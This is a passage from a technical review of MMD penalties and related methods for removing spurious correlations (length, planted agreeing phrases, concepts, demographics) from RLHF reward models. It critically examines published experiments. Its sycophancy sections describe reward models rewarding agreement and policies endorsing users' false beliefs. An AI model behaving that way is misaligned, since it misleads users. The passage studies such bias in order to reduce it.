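Such a reward model could not achieve a lower training loss than a model that gives every response the same score. If chosen and rejected scores have the same distribution, they have the same average, so the average score difference within pairs is zero. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality then implies that the Bradley–Terry loss is at least −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss of the constant model. A reward model that satisfies both conditions could still rank more than half of the pairs correctly if it scored the chosen response slightly higher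 in many pairs and much lower in a few.

The equation also shows how strongly marginal matching opposes a model that satisfies conditional matching. The squared MMD between the two bins is

(p_m − p_m′)² × (squared MMD between chosen and rejected scores).

In the 70:30 example, the first factor is 0.4² = 0.16. If high and low scores are 1 and 0 and the kernel has σ = 1, the squared MMD between chosen and rejected scores is 0.28, so the penalty is 0.045 before multiplying by λ. The penalty grows as the model better separates chosen responses from rejected ones. Li and colleagues' criticism that the penalty matches chosen responses to rejected ones is therefore partly right for marginal matching when Z and the label are associated.

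If annotators chose the same share of responses in every bin, the first factor is zero and conditional matching implies marginal matching.

### When the spurious variable belongs to the prompt

When the spurious variable is a feature of the prompt, such as the topic of a review the policy must classify or the age of a patient in a medical question, both responses in a pair fall into the same bin. Every bin is therefore half chosen and half rejected, so any reward model that satisfies conditional matching also satisfies marginal matching, but the reverse is not true.

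In a sentiment classification task, each prompt contains a review, the two responses are "positive" and "negative", and the chosen response is the correct one. Suppose the reward model scores "positive" 1 and "negative" 0 if the review mentions food, and does the opposite otherwise. Half of the scores are then 1 and half are 0, both for reviews that mention food and for those that don't. The MMD is therefore zero, and marginal matching can't detect this shortcut at any penalty weight.

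Now suppose that 80% of food reviews are positive and all non-food reviews are negative. Among food reviews, 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones score high, compared with 100% and 0% among non-food reviews. Conditional matching detects the difference between the two groups in both chosen and rejected scores.

However, it does so only because the shortcut makes more errors in one group than in the other. If every food review were positive, the shortcut would make no errors on these data and both penalties would be zero. They would also be zero if 80% of food reviews were positive and 80% of other reviews were negative, because the shortcut would be right 80% of the time in each group. A real reward model's shortcut might still show in the size of its scores, for example if the model separates the two responses more widely when a review mentions food. Conditional matching could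 detect this as a difference in average score, whereas marginal matching would have to rely on a difference in spread, to which a wide kernel is almost insensitive.

Because "chosen" means "correct" here, each comparison mixes positive and negative reviews. Under the causal theory, the comparison should instead be between reviews with the same sentiment, since the reviewer's opinion causes the text. This means comparing the score of the response "positive" between food reviews and other reviews, separately for positive and negative reviews. In the symmetric example, this score is 1 for every positive food review and 0 for every other positive review, so the shortcut is obvious. But this comparison requires data with every combination of topic and sentiment.

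The preference loss does not rule out such shortcuts either. An offset that depends only on the prompt cancels in the loss but, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, an interaction between prompt and response does not. The shortcut "food means positive" is an interaction because it raises one response's score and lowers the other's.

### The concept-bias experiment

Wang and colleagues tested both penalties on shortcuts of this kind. They used three concepts in each of three sets of reviews: price, service and food for Yelp; music, acting and comedy for IMDB film reviews; and size, colour and style for Amazon shoe reviews.

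The concept labels came from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. They used ChatGPT to find frequent concepts, kept those that should not affect sentiment, and had ChatGPT label each review twice, discarding reviews on which the two runs disagreed. They checked the method on one concept in another dataset, where ChatGPT's labels agreed with human labels 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% average agreement among human annotators.

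Wang and colleagues filtered the reviews to strengthen the association between concept and sentiment, then turned each review into a preference pair with the correct label as the chosen response. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the chosen responses. From this model, they trained reward models with no penalty, with marginal matching and with conditional matching. They then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model and tested how each policy classified reviews.

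They report three measures from Zhou and colleagues. Acc@C is accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, and Acc@NoC is accuracy on reviews that don't, both on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The third measure is

Bias@C = (accuracy on positive reviews with the concept − accuracy on positive reviews without it) − (the same difference for negative reviews).

Suppose a policy correctly classifies 95% of positive food reviews and 85% of other positive reviews, but 80% of negative food reviews and 90% of other negative reviews. Bias@C is then (95 − 85) − (80 − 90) = 20 points, although Acc@C and Acc@NoC are both 87.5%. Errors can offset one another in the same way in real data. When Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on unmodified IMDB reviews, Bias@C for music was 12.1 points, although the two accuracies differed by less than 3 points.

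The table averages Wang and colleagues' results over the three concepts in each dataset. Bias is the average absolute value of Bias@C, and accuracy is the average of Acc@C and Acc@NoC.

| Dataset | Bias, no penalty | Bias, marginal | Bias, conditional | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, marginal | Accuracy, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 69.6% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
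| IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 74.1% | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| Amazon | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 63.2% | 61.8% | 83.3% |

Conditional matching gave the smallest bias for eight of the nine concepts, which is consistent with the argument about prompt-level variables. The exception was shoe size, where the bias was 1.6 points with marginal matching and 2.4 with conditional matching. Bias fell most for price on Yelp, from 18.9 points to 0.5.

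Other results don't fit the argument well. Marginal matching should have barely penalized these shortcuts, yet it reduced bias for all nine concepts and cut the average bias by more than half. It may have responded to differences in the spread of scores. It may also have shrunk the rewards, so that PPO changed the policy less. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they used a single initial KL coefficient and included no results for the policy before PPO.

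On IMDB, conditional matching lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 59.1%, while marginal matching raised it to 87.9%. A policy that guessed at random would have an expected Bias@C of zero, so some of the reduction in bias under conditional matching may reflect worse classification. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between bias and accuracy and leave its cause to future work. But on Amazon, conditional matching raised accuracy by 20 points and marginal matching lowered it slightly.

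The comparison also changes the penalty's weight along with its type. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 on Yelp, 0.1 on Amazon and 0.3 on IMDB for conditional matching, and to 0.5, 1 and 3 for marginal matching. They don't report results at other weights for this experiment. The drop in accuracy on IMDB could therefore come from conditional matching itself, from its higher weight there than on the other two datasets, or from variation between PPO runs.

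The policy trained without a penalty was a surprisingly weak classifier. Its accuracy on Yelp ranged from 59% to 79%, while DistilBERT, which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on their own concept-biased versions of Yelp, reached 90% to 98%. DistilBERT's bias was also smaller, at 4 to 6 points. Something other than the concept association probably damaged the unpenalised policy.

An accurate classifier can't have a large Bias@C, because on balanced test sets the size of Bias@C is at most twice the sum of the two error rates. For price under conditional matching, the error rates were 2.8% and 1.0%, so Bias@C could not have exceeded about 7.5 points. Much of the reduction in Bias@C on Yelp may therefore have come from the recovery in accuracy, whatever caused it.

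Finally, it is unclear what association the data contained. Zhou and colleagues kept only the majority sentiment among reviews that mentioned a concept, which was negative for service and shoe size and positive for the other seven concepts. Wang and colleagues say they followed this procedure, but also that they linked all positive reviews to the concept. For food, the procedure would make every review that mentions it positive, while linking all positive reviews to it would mean that every positive review mentions it.

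The sign of Bias@C doesn't show which version is correct. Without a penalty, it was negative for service and size, which fits Zhou and colleagues' version, but it was also negative for acting (−20.9) and style (−10.2), which fits neither. The difference between the versions affects what the experiment tests. If every food review is positive, the food shortcut makes no errors on those reviews, so conditional matching has none to detect.

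### Reweighting the data before matching

Zhou and colleagues reduced concept bias by changing the data instead of adding a penalty. They chose eight concepts on which DistilBERT was noticeably biased after training on the original reviews. For each concept, they balanced the positive and negative labels among the reviews that mentioned it. Doing this by discarding reviews lowered the average size of Bias@C from 4.9 to 3.4 points. Doing it by adding reviews into which ChatGPT had inserted the concept instead lowered it to 2.7 and raised average accuracy on reviews with the concept from 79.2% to 80.4%.

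Reweighting balances the data without discarding or inventing examples. Makar and colleagues give each example the weight

u(y, z) = P(Y = y) · P(Z = z) / P(Y = y, Z = z),

which makes Y and Z independent in the weighted data. They apply the weights to both the prediction loss and the MMD. For preference data, where half of all responses are chosen, the weight is 0.5 divided by the share of responses in the same bin that have the same label.

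In the 70:30 example, chosen long responses and rejected short ones get a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, while rejected long responses and chosen short ones get 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. After weighting, the reward model that gives high scores to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones gives high scores to 50% of responses at each length, so it satisfies both conditions. Applying the weights to the preference loss also helps. If every pair has one long and one short response, a reward model that could detect only length would learn a length bonus of ln(7/3) = 0.85 from the original data and none from the weighted data.

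Whether this correction is right again depends on the annotators. If selection caused the association, the weights remove it, so that good answers make up 50% of both long and short responses instead of 60% and 40% respectively. If annotators favour length, good answers made up half of each group before weighting, but the weights change this to 38% of long responses and 62% of short ones. Marginal matching would then penalise a reward model that detected only quality, and would push it to raise the scores of long answers. The preference loss would also still favour length, because the long answer would win 79% of the weighted pairs in which both answers are equally good, down from 90% before weighting.

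Makar and colleagues developed the method for anti-causal data such as images. They say it extends to other causal structures if the association is purely spurious. The example suggests that, for preference data, the association must also not come from the annotators' own taste for Z.

Reweighting also makes estimates noisier, because it relies heavily on rare examples. If annotators chose a share p of long responses and 1 − p of short ones, n weighted examples give about as precise an estimate as 4p(1 − p)n unweighted ones. The factor 4p(1 − p) is 84% when p is 0.7, 36% when p is 0.9 and 19% when p is 0.95. If annotators chose every long response, the method would fail because there would be no rejected long responses to weight up. Makar and colleagues therefore assume that every combination of label and spurious variable occurs. A dataset in which every food review is positive violates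 that assumption, because it lacks the combination of food as topic and negative sentiment.

With many length bins, the two responses in a pair can also have different weights, but the Bradley–Terry loss needs one weight per pair. Makar and colleagues' method was not designed for pairs and doesn't specify how to combine the two weights.

They also warn that a model can overfit the penalty, so that the MMD is small on the training data but not on new data. To choose the penalty weight and bandwidth, they first reject any model whose weighted MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then pick the most accurate of the rest. With five held-out folds, however, a model could pass the test because the estimates are noisy, even if the distributions don't match.

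One of their experiments directly compared the options for detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious variable. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men. The researchers tested each model on data with the same association and on data without it, measuring AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it.

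| Method | AUROC, association removed | AUROC, same association |
|---|---|---|
| No weights or MMD penalty | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Marginal matching only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional matching only | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and marginal matching | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Combining weights with marginal matching worked best when the association was absent. Weights alone did about as well when it was present, so the penalty mainly made the model more robust to the change in the association. These results are averages over only five runs.

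Conditional matching was also valid in theory, because the disease affects the image. Makar and colleagues suspect that it did worse because it divides each batch by label. If a batch has 16 images and 10% of them show the disease, the comparison among diseased patients uses only about two images. In a separate experiment on bird pictures, conditional matching was much less accurate than the weighted method at a batch size of 16, and its AUROC varied more between runs at every batch size they tried.

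Some combinations of label and bin can be rare in preference data, even though neither label is rare overall. Suppose annotators chose only 5% of the responses in one bin, and a batch contains 26 responses from that bin. On average, about one of them will be chosen. Conditional matching would have to estimate a distribution from that single score, while reweighting would give it a weight of 10.

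## Measured effects on response length and sycophantic phrasing

Length and agreeing phrases are features of the response, so they can differ between the two responses in a pair, and a reward bonus for either can change which response wins. Wang and colleagues tested the MMD penalty on both features, training a policy for each and examining its responses. Two other groups have since compared the penalty with their own methods, but they measured only the reward models.

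### Win rate at a given length

For the length experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the chosen responses in AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and preference pairs. They trained their reward models and policies from this starting model, then compared each policy's responses with the starting model's and computed

score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / N,

where N is the number of comparisons. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% scores 70, so the score moves away from 50 twice as fast as an ordinary win rate.

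A policy can often raise its score by writing more, so it is more useful to compare policies of similar length. The researchers plotted 60 policies trained with the penalty against 56 baseline policies. They drew a smoothed curve through each set and its Pareto frontier, the policies that no other policy in the set beats on both score and brevity. Marginal and conditional matching both gave higher curves than the baseline, and the frontier was also better.

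This is the best-designed of their experiments, because varying the KL coefficient on both sides means that smaller reward scores alone can't explain the result. But the results appear only in plots, with no error bars or table of scores and lengths, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Each point is a single training run, and lucky runs are more likely to end up on the frontier because it includes only the best points. The appendix describes the 60 policies as conditional, although the plots show both variants. If marginal matching had its own 60, the two variants together had about twice as many chances as the baseline to produce a lucky run.

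The baseline was weaker than its 56 policies suggest. It subtracted a fixed amount of reward per unit of length during PPO, and the researchers tried seven amounts: 0, 0.000001, 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. If the unit is a token, the four smallest amounts deduct at most 0.01 points for 1,000 extra tokens, far too little to offset a sizeable length bonus. Those four amounts were used for 32 of the policies, so only the other 24 had a length penalty that could have mattered much.

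Wang and colleagues don't name the judge that decided the wins in the length experiment. In their demographic experiment, the judge was GPT-4o, which was instructed not to let length influence its verdict. If a language model also judged the length experiment, it may have favoured long responses even if it was given similar instructions. This bias would matter little when comparing policies whose responses are equally long, but it would make policies with short responses look worse than those with long ones.

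In the other length test, which used 50 sampled responses per prompt, reward models with larger penalty weights ranked shorter responses higher. This doesn't establish that the new rankings were better. Random scoring would give the same average length at every rank, and overcorrection would put the shortest responses first. To distinguish these cases from a successful correction, we would need each reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences, which the ranking plot doesn't show.

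### Length bias on mathematical answers

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure the penalty's effect on response length as part of evaluating their own method, CausalRM. Their comparison also includes ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues.

ODIN is designed to reduce length bias. It puts two linear heads on the reward model's representation, one for length and one for quality, and penalises the correlation between reward and length. Developers then train the policy on the quality head alone.

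CausalRM needs no label for the spurious variable. It splits the representation of a prompt and response into a "causal" part with 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" part with 512. The training loss has four components:

- A linear head predicts the reward from the causal part alone, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
- A second head tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while training pushes that part to make the prediction fail.
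- A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both parts together, so that neither can simply discard everything.
- A KL term for each part limits how much information it holds.

This loss doesn't identify which predictive features are spurious. If length helps to predict preferences, the second component pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the decoder then encourages keeping it in the causal part. The limit on information may remove length from the causal part if it adds little to the prediction, but the design doesn't guarantee this, so whether CausalRM is insensitive to length has to be tested empirically.

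Yang and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They grouped the correct solutions in the test set by length, averaged the normalised reward in each group, and took the standard deviation of those averages, which would be zero if the average reward didn't vary with length. They also measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct solution scored higher, on problems like those in training and on five other datasets.

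| Reward model | Spread across lengths | Accuracy, similar problems | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.12 | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| MMD penalty | 0.09 | 69.3% | 83.6% |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.1% | 85.6% |

A standard reward model had accuracies of 67.9% and 83.0%, each varying by about 0.3 points between runs. The MMD penalty improved accuracy slightly, which is some evidence that it can reduce length bias without harming the reward model.

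Surprisingly, CausalRM had a third of the MMD model's spread. With a wide kernel, the MMD penalty is roughly proportional to the variance of the bin averages, which is almost what the spread measures. The MMD model was therefore trained to reduce nearly this quantity, whereas CausalRM never received the lengths. The most likely explanation is that the MMD penalty had too little weight. A larger weight should reduce the spread further but might also lower accuracy, so it would be more informative to compare the methods' accuracies at the same spread. Yang and colleagues compare one model per method, and they don't say whether the MMD model used marginal or conditional matching.

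The spread is also an imperfect measure of length bias because it compares solutions to different problems. The standard reward model and two others that Yang and colleagues tested gave longer solutions lower scores, the reverse of the usual bias, possibly because hard problems need long solutions and the models assigned less confidence to those solutions. Scores would then fall with length across problems even if adding a line to a solution did not change its score.

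### Length under the information-theoretic method

Li and colleagues did not compare DIR, their mutual-information method, with the MMD penalty, but their experiments are relevant to what any length penalty can achieve.

In the training data, the chosen examples averaged 623 tokens, including the prompt, and the rejected ones 707. Yet the standard reward model trained on these pairs gave higher scores to longer responses on RM-Bench. The usual explanation for length bias, that annotators simply tend to choose longer responses, can't account for this. The correlation between length and score might come from the pretrained model, from other features that go with length, or from real differences in quality among the test responses. Only the first two would be biases, which is one reason a correlation of zero may be the wrong target.

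Li and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, starting from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy trained with DIR averaged 679 tokens per response, about 10% fewer than the baseline's 754. A large Qwen model, used as judge, chose the DIR policy's responses 54.3% of the time.

They compared DIR with subtracting 0.001 points per token from the reward, the largest deduction Wang and colleagues tried. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 62.8% for the baseline, 61.4% with the deduction and 66.2% with DIR. A fixed deduction applies equally to padding and to a necessary step in a proof, so it can suppress useful text. It is therefore a weak comparison in both groups' experiments, and outperforming it doesn't establish that a method has separated length from quality.

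Increasing DIR's penalty weight from 1 to 10 raised accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered it on the easy pairs, where simple heuristics usually suffice, from 88.9% to 74.9%. Total accuracy changed by less than a point. Accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench, dropped significantly at the larger weight, and the researchers used a weight of 1 in their main experiments. The MMD penalty could have a similar trade-off, which overall accuracy alone would not show.

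### The planted agreeing phrase

To test sycophancy, Wang and colleagues adapted a question-answering dataset by Sharma and colleagues. Each prompt asks a question and adds that the user thinks a particular answer is right but is "really not sure". Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%.

The researchers had only 1,727 examples, so they added general conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset when fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on the chosen responses. They then trained reward models with no penalty, marginal matching or conditional matching, and used PPO for two epochs to train a policy against each. For every test prompt, they sampled 50 responses and searched them for the sycophantic phrase.

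| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses had the phrase |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.67% |
| Marginal matching | 62.64% |
| Conditional matching | 19.78% |

The figures are averages over three PPO runs. They are consistent with a test set of 91 prompts, since 253, 171 and 54 out of 273 (3 × 91) give exactly these percentages. Even with so few prompts, the differences are too large to be sampling noise, but they could partly reflect differences between training runs.

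In theory, conditional matching suits these data better, because the phrase is unrelated to quality among responses with the same label. Marginal matching would penalise even a reward model that scored responses only on correctness, because 80% of the responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 20% of those without it.

By this argument, conditional matching should produce a better reward model, but it won't necessarily make the phrase less common. Suppose the reward model gives c points for a correct answer and b points for the phrase. Responses with the phrase then average 0.8c + b, and the others average 0.2c. Marginal matching requires these averages to be equal, so b must be −0.6c, a deduction for using the phrase. This should push the policy away from the phrase, perhaps too far. In the experiment, however, the phrase remained much more common under marginal matching than under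 conditional matching.

The penalty weights may explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 for each variant but don't report which ones produced the results. If marginal matching damaged the reward model at large weights, they may have chosen a small one for that variant. Even at equal weights, the two penalties would differ in strength, because conditional matching counts a phrase bonus twice, once among chosen responses and once among rejected ones. The result is therefore weak evidence for the theory's reasoning, even though it agrees with the theory's recommendation.

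### What counting all 50 responses measures

The metric exaggerates differences between policies that nearly always use the phrase. If every response contains it independently with probability p, the chance that all 50 do is p⁵⁰. This is 61% for p = 0.99 and 8% for p = 0.95. Applying the formula in reverse to the published figures gives the following rates:

| Reward model | All 50 responses | Implied rate per response |
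|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.67% | 99.8% |
| Marginal matching | 62.64% | 99.1% |
| Conditional matching | 19.78% | 96.8% |

On this assumption, the drop from 93% to 20% corresponds to a drop of three percentage points in how often a user would see the phrase. The true reduction could be far larger, because prompts probably differ. The published figure for the conditional policy is compatible with any rate per response from 19.78% to 98.4%. The rate would be 19.78% if the policy always used the phrase on 19.78% of prompts and never on the rest, and 98.4% if it used the phrase in 49 out of 50 responses on each of the remaining prompts.

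The definition is also unclear. Wang and colleagues first describe checking whether the phrase appears in "any" of the 50 responses, then say the table counts prompts where all 50 contain it. The second definition is more plausible. If the table counted prompts with at least one occurrence, and every response had the same chance of containing the phrase, the policy trained without a penalty would have used it in only about 5% of responses. Yet the starting model had learned from chosen responses in which the phrase was common, and Wang and colleagues say it tended to produce the phrase by default.

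The results lack a comparison with that starting model. If the phrase doesn't affect the reward, it should stay about as common as it was before PPO. If the starting model used the phrase in 80% of responses, independently each time, all 50 responses would contain it for about 0.001% of prompts. A result of 19.78% would then mean that the reward model still rewarded the phrase. If the starting model instead used the phrase almost always on some prompts and rarely on others, 19.78% could mean that the bias had gone, or that the reward model now penalised the phrase. Comparing the average rate per response before and after PPO would distinguish these cases.

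### Planted phrases in reward model tests

Accuracy on preference pairs avoids the problem of counting all 50 responses, though it doesn't measure the policy's behavior. Yang and colleagues measured this accuracy using a different opening, "Sure, here is the response:", which signals compliance rather than agreement with an opinion. They added the opening to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF, drawing independently for each response. In the test data, they added it to 30% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones. They tested on HH-RLHF and on four other datasets to see whether the results carried over.

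| Reward model | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no prefix in training or test | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| Standard | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The planted prefix lowered the standard reward model's score by 11.4 points on HH-RLHF and 5.8 on the other datasets. The MMD penalty recovered 69% of the drop in each case. This is the clearest evidence that the penalty works on a planted phrase, and it comes from researchers who were promoting a different method.

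Some of the damage probably happened during training, because a prefix that predicts most of the training labels leaves less for the reward model to learn from the content. The prefix appears on only one of the two responses in 42% of test pairs, and in half of those it is on the chosen one, where a bias towards it helps. A reward model that always preferred the prefixed response in these pairs, but otherwise ranked responses as well as the undamaged one, would have an expected accuracy of 0.58 × 70.6% + 0.21 × 100% + 0.21 × 0%, or 62%. The standard model scored 59.2%, so it had apparently also become worse at judging the rest of the response.

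InfoRM came within 0.6 points of the MMD penalty on both measures, even though it only limits how much information the reward model's representation can hold and needs no label for the prefix. Knowing which phrase to target therefore brought little benefit in this comparison. As with length, though, a different penalty weight might have changed the result.

CausalRM was more accurate than the MMD model by 3.5 points on HH-RLHF and 3.3 points on the other datasets. Part of this lead is unrelated to the planted prefix, because CausalRM also beat the standard reward model by 1.7 points on HH-RLHF and 2.6 points on the other datasets when there was no prefix. Testing the MMD model on the clean data would show how much of the remaining difference comes from resisting the prefix.

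Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to responses in HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, and varied how strongly it predicted the label. They tested reward models by adding the phrase only to rejected responses, so a model that favours it loses accuracy. The table shows results when 80% of the training examples contained the phrase.

| Share of planted phrases on the chosen response | Standard, unmodified test | Standard, phrase on rejected | DIR, unmodified test | DIR, phrase on rejected |
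|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

The standard model followed the planted association closely. Adding the phrase to rejected responses in the test raised its accuracy when the phrase had usually marked rejected responses in training, made almost no difference when the phrase had been uninformative, and lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when it had usually marked chosen responses. DIR limited that fall to one point. But at 50%, where there was no association to remove, the same addition raised DIR's accuracy by 4.1 points. This suggests that DIR had learned to penalise the phrase, so its high accuracy on the modified test does not come only from ignoring it.

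Li and colleagues also penalised length and the phrase together, which matters because real preference data contain several biases at once. The phrase appeared in 40% of the training examples, and in 70% of those it was on the chosen response. The correlation between reward and length was 0.481 for the standard model, 0.424 with the length penalty alone and 0.445 with both penalties. When the phrase was on the rejected response, accuracy was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% with the phrase penalty alone and 84.4% with both. Each penalty was less effective when combined with the other, but the joint model still improved on the standard one on both measures. The MMD penalty has not been comparably tested with two spurious variables of such different kinds.

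### Users who are wrong

Sycophancy usually means more than an opening phrase. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't measure this, because the user in their template always suggests the correct answer. "Yes, you are right." is therefore true, and a policy doesn't become more honest when it stops writing it.

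The training data could even teach ordinary sycophancy. In each pair, the chosen response gives the correct answer, which is also the user's answer, and the rejected response gives a different one. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly by checking whether the response repeats the user's answer. If it gave 1 point for doing so and 0 otherwise, whether or not the response contained the phrase, it would satisfy conditional matching exactly. It would also reward a policy for endorsing any mistake a user made.

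Changing Z from the phrase to agreement itself would not help on these data, because every chosen response agrees with the user and every rejected one disagrees. Conditional matching would therefore have nothing to compare, and marginal matching would oppose the preference loss. Separating agreement from correctness requires prompts in which the user is wrong.

*SWAY* (2026) treats sycophancy as a counterfactual property, as the theory behind the MMD penalty does. It keeps the content of a prompt fixed, reverses the user's stated view, and measures how the model's output changes:

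S = log[ (P(A | user favours A) + τ) / (P(A | user opposes A) + τ) ],

where P(A | …) is the share of prompts on which the model supports position A, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the model supports A on 80% of prompts when the user favours it and 40% when the user opposes it, S is about log 2, or 0.69. A model that ignores the user's view scores zero.

A similar test would suit a reward model if it used score differences instead of raw scores. Reversing the user's view changes the prompt, which may shift the scores of all responses by the same amount. Subtracting the score of a response opposing A from that of the response supporting A cancels this shift, so the difference can be compared across the two versions of the prompt.

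Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, tested the MMD penalty on the same question-answering data, but with prompts in which the user suggests either the correct answer or an incorrect one. In the training data, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the chosen responses to users who were right and 20% of the rejected responses to users who were wrong. They varied these shares in the test data, reaching 10% and 90% respectively at the most extreme setting.

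Their own method, CARD, learns a two-part compressed representation of the text and uses HSIC to make one part independent of the spurious variable. The reward model then uses only that part. The table gives each model's accuracy at its worst test setting, averaged over eight trials.

| Reward model | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.47 |
| Random scores | 0.49 |
| MMD penalty | 0.54 |
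| CARD | 0.63 |

The MMD penalty raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly above chance. However, the reward models in this test were very weak. They were small networks trained on the output of BERT, which probably could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers in most cases. Ng and colleagues report that CARD stayed within 0.05 of a model trained on data without the phrase, so even that model's accuracy was at most about 0.68 at CARD's worst setting. A reward model with so little ability to evaluate the answer has little besides the phrase to base its score on. The penalty might help a larger model more, or be less necessary.

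The test still used an inserted phrase, so it measured the reward model's reliance on the wording more than on agreement itself. It also involved no policy training, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained with the MMD penalty would correct a mistaken user more often.

Tests closer to real sycophancy have used other remedies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had preferred the correct answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. The remedy was to find and remove a direction in the representation that separates agreeing from disagreeing responses. This cut one 8-billion-parameter model's switching rate on BigBench questions from 36.5% to 16.0%. Another model's rate fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on general-knowledge questions but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on mathematics.

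The same tests recorded how often a user's correct suggestion fixed a reward model's error. Any remedy, including the MMD penalty, needs this check because a user's opinion can be evidence. A reward model that ignored every suggestion would never be misled by a mistaken user, but its errors would also remain when a well-informed user suggested the right answer.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) studied cases where users say they like or dislike a text before asking for an evaluation. Its reward model combines ratings of named behaviours, including sycophancy, so the developer can penalise sycophancy explicitly. The fitted model initially gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the written principles behind the preference labels discouraged it. Stronger penalties reduced the influence of the user's opinion on the evaluations but did not eliminate it. This reduction carried over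 from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, which were excluded from training.

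## Measured effects on demographic bias

Demographic attributes are harder to treat as spurious than length or an agreeing phrase. They usually appear in the prompt rather than the response, a name can imply them without any keyword, and some requests need different answers for different people. Wang and colleagues tested the MMD penalty on age, gender and race together. Two later projects pursue the same goal without MMD. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) constrains the reward model, while Demir and colleagues leave it unchanged and correct the policy's training.

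### Yes-or-no decisions about people

Wang and colleagues measured bias with Discrim-Eval, a benchmark that Tamkin, Askell and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). It covers 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or offer someone a job, and "yes" is always the favourable answer. The explicit version states the person's age, gender and race. Nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five races give 135 combinations per decision and 9,450 questions in total. In the implicit version, a name such as "Jalen Washington" suggests race and gender, but the question still states the age as a number.

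Tamkin and colleagues convert the model's probability of answering "yes" to log-odds and fit a mixed-effects model:

log-odds of "yes" = baseline + effects of age, gender and race + adjustments for the decision + error.

The demographic effects are averages over all 70 decisions, adjusted so that each decision can have its own baseline and its own sensitivity to each attribute. Gender and race coefficients are differences from a white man, and age is measured from 60 in standard deviations of about 26 years. A coefficient of 1 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, and one of 0.1 raises it to 52.5%.

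Because the effects are averages, a bias in favor of women on loans could cancel out a bias in favor of men on jobs. The model also has no term for combinations of attributes, such as race and gender, so it would attribute a bias that affects only Black women partly to race and partly to gender.

A policy can have small coefficients without making sensible decisions. A policy that answered every question identically would have coefficients of zero, and halving every log-odds value would halve the coefficients without changing any decision. Tamkin and colleagues guarded against this when they tested prompts that told Claude 2 to ignore demographics or stated that discrimination was illegal. The prompts cut the average coefficient to about 0.15, and the new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the originals. Wang and colleagues do not report this correlation for their policies.

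### Results with the MMD penalty

Wang and colleagues kept the 35,567 HH-RLHF examples that contained a word from a list of demographic terms and used 90% of them for training. They sorted the texts into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three genders and five races. The table gives their coefficients for the starting model and for policies trained against three reward models.

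| Questions and attribute | Starting model | No penalty | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, gender | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Explicit, race | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Explicit, age | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Names, gender | 0.227 | 0.181 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Names, race | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.181 | 0.213 |
| Names, age | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
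| Published overall average | 0.171 | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

The overall average of 0.084 seems to contain an arithmetic error. The three name-based coefficients for conditional matching average 0.168, not the published 0.158, which would raise the overall average to 0.089.

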